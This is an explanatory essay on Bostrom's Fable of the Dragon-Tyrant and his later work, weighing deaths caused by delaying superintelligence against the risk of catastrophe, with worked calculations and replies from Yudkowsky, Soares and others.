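# Bostrom's "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" and the cost of delaying AI

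## The fable and its argument about ageing

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), by Nick Bostrom, is a short story in which a dragon eats thousands of people every day until humanity builds a missile and kills it. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, meant the dragon to stand for ageing. The story matters to the debate about AI because some people expect a sufficiently capable AI to cure ageing. If they are right, delaying that AI by a year would mean more people die of ageing.

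That loss is an example of a cost of delay: the good lost because a beneficial technology arrives later, here mainly the lives it would have saved. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, including medical research. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. How bad extinction would be depends partly on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so preventing new lives is not in itself a loss. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so the lives that extinction prevents are part of what makes it bad.

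Bostrom dates his first version of the fable to 2001. The Journal of Medical Ethics accepted his text on 29 April 2004 and published it on 29 April 2005. His website also lists a 2002 appearance in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, but the text there cites works from 2003 and 2004, so it must be a later revision. In April 2018 CGP Grey turned the story into an animated YouTube video, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*. The video found admirers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Clarke (2021), in *CGP Grey*, called it "probably the most moving piece of EA content I know of".

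### The story

At first the dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. Every attempt to kill it fails, and people give up trying. As the dragon grows, its demand rises to eighty thousand people a day and then to a hundred thousand. The victims are always elders, although old people in the fable are as strong and healthy as the young. To manage the deliveries, the king builds a railway that brings a trainload every twenty minutes. He employs registrars to keep track of whose turn it is, collectors to fetch them, clerks to pay pensions to the families, and comforters who travel with the doomed and give them spirits and drugs. Scholars called dragonologists study how to run all this more efficiently. Dragon-related spending takes up a seventh of the economy, the same share of GDP that the United States spent on healthcare when Bostrom wrote.

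Then a dissenting dragonologist shows that a composite material can pierce a dragon scale, and a group of engineers petitions the king to fund a missile made of it. The petition gets lost while the king is away hunting a tiger that has killed one farmer. His troops kill all 163 tigers in the jungle. A second petition ends up in a basement cabinet when he leaves to fight rattlesnakes. He calls a hearing only after the petitioners take their case to the public.

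At the hearing, the lead scientist estimates that the work will take fifteen to twenty years, or perhaps twelve with more money, and says she cannot guarantee success. The king's adviser on morality answers that a finite life is a blessing and that wanting to escape the dragon is undignified. Then a small boy says that the dragon took his grandmother and he wants her back, and the crowd sides with the scientist. The king agrees to pay. The next morning, a billion people realise that the dragon will take them before the missile is ready, and the project becomes everyone's priority. One test missile hits a hospital and kills several hundred patients and staff, but the engineers carry on testing while rescuers are still digging out the bodies. Twelve years after the project began, the missile kills the dragon.

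### The argument, and the price of a year

In a commentary after the story, Bostrom argues from two premises. The first is that the people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to get rid of the dragon. The second is that our situation with ageing is "ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning that it has the same structure in every morally relevant respect. He concludes that we have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing. The conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone would reject the first, so nearly all the disagreement is about the second.

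Bostrom limits his argument to healthy life. He writes that extra years of sickness at the end would be pointless, and he wants people to stay vigorous at ages when they would now be dead. This partly answers Arthur Morris, a reader who wrote to Philosophy Now after the magazine reprinted the fable in 2012. Morris thought that quality of life matters far more than quantity, and Bostrom can agree. Morris also thought that good health does not guarantee happiness, which is true but would be a poor reason to withhold a medicine.

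Bostrom then draws eight lessons. Several explain how a society could tolerate so many deaths: people get used to them, infer from past failures that nobody will ever succeed, and spend their money on managing the damage while neglecting its cause. In the lesson about urgency, Bostrom puts deaths from ageing at about 70 a minute and says that if the cure came in 25 years instead of 24, more people would die in the extra year than live in Canada. Seventy a minute is 100,800 a day, roughly the dragon's final tribute, and about 37 million a year. Canada then had about 32 million people, but it now has more than 40 million, so the comparison is out of date. Longevity advocates have sometimes given higher figures. Fight Aging!'s *The Fable Of The Dragon-Tyrant* puts a year of delay at fifty million preventable deaths, nearly as many as the world's annual deaths from all causes at the time of the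 fable, including the many unrelated to old age.

### The king's week

Only one passage, near the end of the fable, bears on how much risk to take for the sake of speed. Seven days before the planned launch on New Year's Eve, the scientist tells the king that her team has triple-checked everything and could fire that night. Firing a week early would save 700,000 people. But if the missile missed and hit the mountain, the engineers would have to build a new core, which would set the project back about four years. The king thinks for almost an hour, then refuses and sends her back to check everything again.

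Bostrom attaches no probabilities to this decision, but his numbers are enough to show what the king must believe for it to make sense. Four years at 100,000 deaths a day comes to 146 million deaths. Let p be the chance of a miss if they fire tonight, and q the chance of a miss after another week of checks. Firing tonight then costs p × 146 million lives in expectation, and waiting costs 700,000 + q × 146 million. Waiting is the better choice when

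(p − q) × 146 million > 700,000, that is, when p − q > 0.0048.

So the week's delay is worthwhile if the extra checks cut the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point, for instance from 5% to 4.5%. That seems a modest improvement to expect for a weapon with one core and a history of test missiles flying off in the wrong direction. But if earlier checks had already brought the chance of a miss below half a percent, no further checking could justify a week's delay, because too little risk would remain. A second week would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance by another half a point.

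On launch day a young clerk breaks through the fence and begs the king to stop the last train, which is due at the mountain five minutes before the launch. His father is on it, with about a thousand others. The king has kept the trains running because a break in the routine might make the dragon stir and move out of the missile's path, and he refuses again. The margin is far narrower here. With a thousand lives at stake on the train and 146 million on the launch, stopping the train is a mistake if it raises the chance of a miss by more than about one in 146,000. The clerk fairly objects that trains often run five minutes late and the dragon won't notice, but it is hard to predict the dragon's behaviour with that much confidence. Afterwards the clerk accepts that the king could not have saved his father without endangering the launch.

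When the dragon is dead, the king weeps and regrets starting so late, saying they could have done this five or even ten years earlier. At the final rate of tribute, five years of delay means over 180 million deaths, about 260 times the toll of the week he spent on checks. He asks the clerk's forgiveness, but he never says that he should have fired early, and none of Bostrom's eight lessons faults him for waiting. Bostrom regrets the years spent on tigers, rattlesnakes and lost petitions. A reader can therefore accept the fable's plea to start and fund the work quickly and still agree with the king's decision to finish the checks before launching.

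The king's problem is easier than it might have been because people can try again if the missile misses. They would have to wait four more years while the dragon kept killing, so the king is comparing deaths during one wait with deaths during another. If a launch ended in an existential catastrophe, there would be no second attempt. Bostrom deals with that case in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) and in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence.

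### Kass and the case for a finite life

Bostrom says he took the phrases in the adviser's speech at the hearing mostly verbatim from the adviser's living counterparts. His footnote names Leon Kass, the physician and ethicist who then chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) worries that the pursuit of longer life will distract people from "living well rather than merely staying alive", and writes of each creature's "species-specified" nature. The adviser's remark that finitude is a blessing for everyone, "whether he knows it or not", comes from Kass's essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published two years earlier in First Things. Bostrom invented the speech's last step, that human beings fulfil their nature by getting eaten.

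Kass's case is more careful than the adviser's. In the earlier essay he lists four benefits of mortality. He first suggests that more years might not bring proportionately more pleasure, and doubts, for example, that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more tennis. He also argues that a deadline makes people take their lives seriously, that beauty and love owe some of their force to the knowledge that they will pass, and that courage or self-sacrifice requires a life that one can lose. The 2003 essay adds a social argument. If everyone chose an ageless body, sons would never surpass their fathers in strength, the old would have little reason to make way, and the young would take longer to grow up. It would be "increasingly a world hostile to children". Such views were respectable in medicine at the time. Smith (2003) wrote that "Death gives life meaning" in *Death, come closer*,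 an editorial in the BMJ, the medical journal he edited.

Bostrom has the boy refute these arguments by crying for his grandmother, but this doesn't answer Kass. Kass says that there is no virtue in an untimely death and that bereavement is painful. He could grant everything the boy says and still hold that a life without a built-in limit would be worse. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan answers Kass more directly. In remarks that Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass* reproduces, Callahan, then 75, says that knowing he will die has not made him think more seriously about life, and denies that our humanity can depend on how long we live. This is one man's experience, but Kass's evidence is similar, drawn largely from Homer, Montaigne and Wallace Stevens. Kass also weakens his case by allowing that the desire to understand things, and perhaps the best friendships, could keep growing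 without a deadline. He suggests that the right length for a life is about three generations: one for growing up, one for flourishing and raising successors, and one for looking on. This is a fair description of the lives people have now, but it gives little reason to think longer ones would be worse.

Kass's social worries are harder to dismiss, and Bostrom passes over them quickly. He replies that social orders exist to benefit people, and that it is generally good for people to have their lives saved. If overpopulation became a problem, people might have fewer children and have them later, find more efficient technology, or settle space. But Kass fears that individuals themselves would end up worse off once everyone had made the same choice, so he is not setting society above its members. Still, his objection succeeds only if stalled careers and a shortage of children would be worse than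 100,000 deaths a day, and few people would introduce ageing into a world without it to make old people retire.

Platypus Innovation Blog's *How Nick Bostrom's "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" is an elitist folly* (2019), written after its author saw the CGP Grey video, makes a different complaint. It objects to the fable as a proposal for how society should spend its money. Kass, too, thinks it matters that millions die each year of malaria, AIDS and malnutrition, partly because they lack basic medicine. Bostrom would presumably reply that the king in the fable makes this mistake when he hunts a tiger while the dragon goes on eating people. But malaria kills far more people than the tiger does, and doctors already know how to treat it. Where the next dollar saves the most lives depends on the cost and the odds of success as well as on how many people each cause kills.

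### Where ageing is unlike a dragon

The analogy is also weakest on the odds of success. In the fable, someone has already pierced a dragon scale by the time the king pays for the missile. Bostrom places real research on ageing earlier in the story, somewhere between the lone sage's prediction and that demonstration, and concedes that scientists disagree about whether a cure is possible even in principle. Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, report that ageing has since turned out to be malleable, which opens the possibility of delaying chronic disease and lengthening healthy life, though this would still fall far short of a cure for ageing.

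Holm (2004) had raised a related doubt in *Slaying the dragon of the ages*, a letter to the Journal of Medical Ethics. Holm, a bioethicist who said he agreed with much of Bostrom's commentary, pointed out that life extension would only reduce the number of people on the trains to the dragon. People who did not age would still die of something, so killing the dragon would require immortality, and bodily immortality would require indestructibility. He wondered whether researchers were more likely to produce "an anorexic tablet for dragons". This weakens the image more than the argument, since halving the number of people the dragon eats would still be well worth doing. It even helps Bostrom against Kass, because people who did not age would still be mortal and could still risk their lives for something, though they would lose the visible deadline on which Kass also relies.

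Both doubts affect how many deaths a year's delay would cause. Bostrom's figure of 37 million depends on a cure arriving, on its preventing every death from ageing, and on a year's delay in the work moving its arrival by a full year. If the research has one chance in ten of succeeding, the expected toll of the same delay is 3.7 million deaths, and if success would also prevent only half the deaths, it is under two million. Slow distribution makes less difference than one might think, because a delay at the start also pushes back every later stage of the roll-out. The health of the survivors matters too. The dragon's victims are vigorous, so anyone who escapes it goes home to a healthy life, whereas a real patient of 85 would need a treatment that reversed the damage already done. A treatment that only postponed death would give that patient the frail extra years that Bostrom himself calls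 pointless.

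## Speed against safety, from "Astronomical Waste" to the AI debate of 2025

Before the fable appeared in print, Bostrom had already worked out how much a delay matters when failure is permanent. In "Astronomical Waste", a paper in Utilitas, Bostrom (2003) asked how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could, and his answer depends on whose lives count.

### One percentage point against ten million years

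Other stars are already burning, but their energy supports nobody until people settle near them. Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumes it has 10¹³ stars, each able to support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at any one time. If each of them lives for about a century, every second of delay loses more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives. That is his cautious estimate, and if minds could run on computers, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second. The exact numbers don't matter to him, as long as they are huge.

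They seem to make an overwhelming case for speed, since bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could save. Bostrom raises this conclusion in order to reject it. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can only hope to change the date of settlement by years or decades. Suppose that the settled future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. Arriving d years late loses d billionths of its value, while raising the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value. The two are equal when

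d ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.01, that is, when d = 10 million years.

Bostrom states only the result, that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth over 10 million years of delay. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one part in a billion. On the impersonal view, then, safety takes priority over speed whenever the two conflict, and he sums up this advice as "Minimize existential risk!"

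This exchange rate depends on counting a good life the same whenever someone lives it. Bostrom is right that the waste would still be enormous with some discounting of the future, but even a modest discount rate would greatly reduce the figure of ten million years. If we discount value by 1% a year, postponing everything by one year loses 1% of the total, so a percentage point of risk is worth only about a year's delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, as Bostrom notes. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2023) objects instead that many actions could affect humanity's long-term potential, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't show that preventing existential catastrophe is the best of them. This objection gives people who hold the impersonal view more to be careful about, but no new reason to hurry.

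### If only existing people count

Bostrom then asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. In practice, this view counts the people alive now. It excludes possible future people and nearly all the people who will actually be born later. Bostrom explains in a footnote that any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg. Different choices therefore lead to different people, so no choice makes a particular future person better or worse off.

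If none of the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would cut an average of about 40 years from each of their lives, or about 240 billion years in total. He places this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. Where someone should put their effort would depend on where they could do the most good.

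But Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give living people less than, say, a 1% chance of benefiting. Machine intelligence might take off within their lifetimes, or nanotechnology might let doctors halt and reverse ageing, and technological forecasts have a poor record. The benefit could also be vast. Extra money does little for people who already have enough, and Bostrom doubts that Bill Gates is dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and each further gain of that kind might not be worth much less than the one before. Even a small chance of living for perhaps billions of subjective years could then dominate the calculation.

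A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to worry both that a catastrophe will deprive everyone of this future and that some people will die of old age before it arrives. Bostrom writes that this should lead her "to emphasize speed of technological development". When speed and safety conflict, he says, the total utilitarian should always choose safety, while the person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from old age against the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone. He doesn't say which risk is greater. The abstract of *Astronomical Waste* is more cautious: person-affecting utilitarians should accept "a modified version" of the conclusion that safety comes first. Advocates of speed can fairly cite the paper for the claim that speed matters, but not for the claim that it should take priority over safety.

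The choice between speed and caution depends on whether a year of waiting is more likely to kill someone than the extra danger of building AI a year early. It doesn't depend on how good the future would be. A woman who dies of old age a year before the cure loses the same future as a woman who dies in a catastrophe, so if that future were ten times as good, both deaths would be ten times as bad and the choice would stay the same. A better future only makes both dangers more important compared with other problems, such as poverty.

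### Bostrom on AI, 2003 to 2014

In the same year, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) recommended developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He expected it to eliminate ageing and disease, but he based the recommendation on existential risk. He thought that someone would probably build superintelligence eventually, so humanity would have to face its dangers anyway. Advanced nanotechnology, used in war or terrorism, was another threat to the species, and a superintelligence could help to contain it. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both in turn. Someone who cares only about existential risk can accept this argument for speed, because it doesn't depend on the people who would die waiting.

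In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still wants superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, but he is less keen on speed than before. In chapter 14 he argues that, on the impersonal view, faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. He then gives about a page to the other view, under the heading "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". As in 2003, the reason is that people alive today are likely to die within a century, and advanced technology might save them.

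The heading is firmer than anything in the earlier paper, but it covers only one of the two perspectives. The book's last sentence calls reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, agrees that the person-affecting view probably favours speeding up many technologies for now. But it adds that once living people have a reasonable chance of very long lives, anyone who holds the view "should be scared of existential risk again", because they would have much more to lose.

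### The claim enters the AI debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence, at first favored speed. In *Sites*, an announcement of his new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In *The Plan to Singularity* he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, because he thought that was the probable deadline for reaching it before more destructive technologies arrived. His reasoning is close to Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology. He also founded the Atlanta-based Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which, according to the New Statesman (2025), set out to create a transhuman AI.

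Yudkowsky later changed his mind about the danger. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Nate Soares recall that he spent several years as an accelerationist before recognising that "AI alignment didn't come free". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. A reader commenting beneath *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the realisation to late 2002. Yudkowsky still wanted the benefits, and he and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

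The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a blunt case for speed in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023), that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder" (Fortune, 2023). A Fortune columnist asked the next day whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and whether Andreessen had considered the lives that AI might end (Fortune, 2023).

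The columnist's first question is weaker than it looks, because halting the most capable general systems would also delay any medicine that only they could invent. The second question shows a gap in Andreessen's argument: he counts the deaths that slowing down would cause but not the deaths it might prevent. By his standard, the king in the fable committed murder when he took another week to check the missile, because 700,000 people died during that week.

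Andreessen was also a prominent supporter of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), in The New Atlantis, traces e/acc to engineers' frustration with timid technology companies and with a culture they thought too fearful of the future. The death count was not what united the movement. Its founders said they supported work on aligning AI but objected to letting fear determine the pace of development.

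Some accelerationists thought Bostrom had come over to their side in November 2023, when he gave an interview to the website UnHerd. He said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, and that all the paths to really great futures ultimately lead through superintelligence. Asked if he regretted his focus on risk, he said yes. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reproduces the exchange at length and records the reaction. Jordan Chase-Young announced on social media that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk, and the economist Tyler Cowen linked to the post with the words "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". Peter Thiel had already used the nickname.

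They were reading too much into it. In the same answers Bostrom called a permanent ban on AI unlikely, though less so than a year before, and said that people should be slightly more worried about AI than they were. He feared that the worry would grow out of control and that AI would never be built, or would be delayed for a thousand years while civilisation destroyed itself in some other way. The impersonal view gives just as much reason to fear that. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, said that its leaders would regard never building AGI, an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as the worst catastrophe in history. Bensinger disagreed with Bostrom about the odds, because he thought society was far more likely to do too little about the risk than too much. One can believe all this and still support a delay of ten or twenty years.

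By October 2025 Bostrom's emphasis had apparently shifted. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that Bostrom hinted at favouring a rush towards superintelligence in an interview with Jonas von Essen that month. Bostrom made the full argument in his 2026 paper.

Participants in this debate now mostly cite the deaths attributed to delay without referring to the dragon fable. Andreessen's lines about murder don't rely on it, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention a fable when they set out and answer the view that delaying superintelligence "literally costs lives". A daily death count is easier to repeat than a story about a railway and a missile, but it leaves out the story's king, who decides to wait.

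### What a year of delay would have to achieve

The claim that delay leads to more deaths is easy to test with numbers. Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence would immediately prevent all these deaths, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. Let the probability of failure, or catastrophe risk, be p if the launch happens now and q if it happens a year from now.

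Launching now kills p × 8.2 billion people in expectation. Waiting lets 62 million die first and then exposes the survivors to the risk q. Waiting therefore costs fewer lives when

p − q > 0.76% × (1 − q).

If the remaining risk q is small, the last factor is close to one, and the expected gain from waiting a year equals the expected loss when the wait cuts the risk by about 0.76 percentage points. A year of safety work that lowered the risk from 10% to 9% would therefore be justified despite the 62 million deaths in that year, but one that lowered it from 2% to 1.8% would not. Andreessen is right on the narrower point that slowing down without making AI any safer would lead to more deaths and gain nothing.

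Whether 0.76 percentage points is a large reduction in risk depends on one's ethical view. On the impersonal view, which counts a billion-year future, it would justify delaying superintelligence by 7.6 million years. If only people now alive count, it would justify one year. Even then, a week's delay requires a far smaller reduction in risk than it did for the king. A miss would set him back four years, so his extra week had to cut the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point. A week's delay to superintelligence, during which 1.2 million people would die, has to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.015 points.

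The assumption that superintelligence would immediately prevent every death favors the case for speed. The 170,000 daily deaths include accidents and other tragedies that medicine can't always prevent. If superintelligence prevented half of all deaths, the break-even would fall to roughly 0.38 points. The calculation also assumes that a year's pause delays the cures by a full year. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. About 31 million people die in half a year, but the pause would have led to that many additional deaths only if it had delayed the end of all death by the full six months. If researchers had later made up some of the lost time, it would have led to fewer.

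Counting lives also treats every death as equal, whatever the victim's age. That makes sense if all survivors can expect the same very long future. If superintelligence could restore only an ordinary lifespan, a year's deaths would count for less relative to extinction, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

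In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if AI companies build AI smarter than people at everything, the result will be "the end of life on Earth", as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises it. They answer the case for speed in the online supplement, where Yudkowsky recalls his accelerationist years.

They begin by calling "now or never" a false choice, because people can take the time to build superintelligence properly and have its benefits later. This is right at almost any level of risk, provided that the extra time really makes the launch safer, and it refutes any argument that treats a delay as a permanent ban. But some people will die before the benefits arrive. If they come in 2060 instead of 2030, a woman who is 85 today will almost certainly not live to receive them.

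Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a delay would lose any lives, because superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This part of their reply depends almost entirely on their estimate of the risk, which Bostrom describes as almost certain doom. The formula includes the factor 1 − q, where q is the remaining risk. If disaster is certain, the factor is zero and nothing is lost by waiting, because an early launch would have saved nobody. If the remaining risk is 95%, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the risk by only 0.04 percentage points. If the remaining risk is 10%, the break-even is 0.68 points. Most of the people who died during the delay would then have lived if the launch had gone ahead, so someone who accepts the 10% can't dismiss those deaths by saying that AI would have killed the same people.

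Yudkowsky and Soares also think that sick and dying people would probably do better if humanity backed off from superintelligence, because they could be saved in other ways, such as gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI systems built narrowly for medical research. These are worth pursuing whatever the risk from superintelligence, and the more deaths they prevent in the meantime, the less harm waiting does. But whether they give a dying patient better odds than an immediate launch depends on how dangerous the launch is. If it carries a 95% risk, it gives someone who would otherwise die within the year a 5% chance of survival, and ordinary medicine might well beat that. If the risk is 10%, medicine would have to save nine in ten such patients to match it.

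Their other alternative is brain preservation, which means storing people's brains after death until doctors can revive them. They argue that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a properly preserved person. Bostrom could hardly call this far-fetched, since in 2003 he listed the revival of frozen patients among the likely achievements of superintelligence. If it works, people who die during a delay could be revived, so a delay would cause far fewer permanent deaths even when the risk of launching is small. But nobody has revived a preserved brain, and hardly anyone arranges to have theirs preserved. To prevent most of the permanent deaths during a delay, hospitals would have to offer preservation to most of the 170,000 people who die each day, including those who die suddenly or far from any hospital.

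Yudkowsky and Soares also object that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure, and nobody has asked the families. This objection doesn't depend on how patients would fare or require a 95% risk, since most people would expect to be asked about even a 5% chance of being killed. But a decision to wait would also be made without asking the people it affects, including any patients who would have taken the gamble.

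## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch

In 2003 Bostrom left open how someone who counts only existing people should weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe. He works out an answer in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026 that was still at version 1.0 in August.

The calculation covers only people alive now. Bostrom had planned a companion analysis from the impersonal view, but he put it off and warns that it "might never get done". He also keeps to what he calls mundane considerations, meaning secular ones that most educated people would recognise. This leaves out aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these matter, but expects them to obscure simpler points.

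Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. He prefers this to the comparison some opponents of superintelligence make between building it and playing Russian roulette, because not building it isn't safe either. Without a medical breakthrough, everyone alive today will die within decades. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but rising risk of dying each day. The operation might kill him, but if it works, he gains many years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, if he expects to live long enough to meet one. The heart patient comparison fits a dying person better than an average one, who has 40 years left in Bostrom's model and can wait much longer for a better surgeon.

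### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he supposes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

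(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x < 97%.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each of those 60 years were also twice as good as a year of life now, the limit would rise to 67%.

Bostrom's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", but in the comments beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that calling 97% acceptable would risk being highly misleading. He meant only that life expectancy would rise, and he picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the point. A launch with a 96% chance of killing everyone at once would still raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Anyone facing such a risk would want to know whether it was likely to fall.

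### How long to wait

Suppose that an immediate launch carries a catastrophe risk of p₀, and that safety work cuts the risk at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Let m₀ be yearly mortality before the launch and m₁ yearly mortality after a successful one. To match the life expectancies above, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are then

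E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁.

The term before the plus sign is the time people live while they wait. The term after it is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best moment comes when a little more waiting would do as much harm as good. If the risk now stands at p, another year of safety work lowers it by about r × p. During that year a fraction m₀ of people die, and 1 − p of them would have survived a launch. There is also a small credit, m₁, for the year that people live through in the meantime. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

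r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p).

Solving this for p, and then for the time that p₀ takes to fall that far, produces Bostrom's formula for the best wait:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

If the number in square brackets is one or less, the best time to launch is now.

If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk (r is about 0.105), the best wait is about eight months when the starting risk is 20% and 9.4 years when it is 50%. Both launches happen at a risk of about 19%, because the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), doesn't depend on the starting risk.

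This is far below 97%. With a starting risk of 50%, an immediate launch would give people 700 years on average, which is much better than 40. But waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though a fifth of them would die first. Someone who cites the 97% as a reason to launch now ignores this better option. With a starting risk of 20%, waiting matters much less, since the eight-month wait adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120.

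The best wait also depends heavily on how fast the risk falls:

| Yearly fall in risk | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An early launch is best when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves so little, and a fairly early one is best when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. The longest waits are best when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but not hopeless. If the risk never falls, the best choice is to launch now if the risk is 95% and never to launch if it is 99%.

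Nobody has measured the rate of progress, so choosing a row is a matter of judgement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) borrows a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a more careful approach lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The paper treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause, so the risk falls by nearly half in a year. If safety work could keep reducing the risk at that rate, Bostrom's formula would give a best wait of just under five years for a starting risk of 75%. The example's probabilities are judgements too, but they show that people who take the danger very seriously can expect much faster progress than 10% a year.

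### The death rate in the model

Bostrom's model assumes a yearly mortality of 2.5%, which would mean about 205 million deaths next year. His own count of daily deaths puts the actual rate at 0.76%, the figure that set the break-even for a one-year delay, so the model's rate is about three times too high for the near future.

The discrepancy arises because Bostrom derives a constant death rate from an average of 40 remaining years, but the real rate isn't constant. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now, so the model gets the average right but places many of the deaths too early. This doesn't affect the 97% limit, which depends only on the average, but it matters a great deal for a wait of a few months or years, because the harm of waiting is the number of people who die during it.

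With a death rate of 0.76% a year instead of 2.5%, and risk still falling by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to about eleven years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to 20 if it is 50%. In both cases, the risk at launch is about 6%. These waits are upper limits, because the best time to launch in this model depends on the death rate at that time, and the rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If it had reached 1% by then, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% would be a little over eight and a half years.

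The correction matters less when safety improves quickly. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the correction lengthens the best wait from 2.6 years to 4.3. But Bostrom's impression that the best delays are mostly short depends partly on a death rate that people in rich countries typically reach only in old age.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. With the risk falling by 10% a year and mortality back at 2.5%, they change the best wait as follows, each row building on the one above:

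| Model | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Moderate aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years are distant and so count for little, whereas the deaths in a failed launch would be immediate. At 3% a year, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The gain from a successful launch shrinks from a factor of 35 to less than two, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to about 44%.

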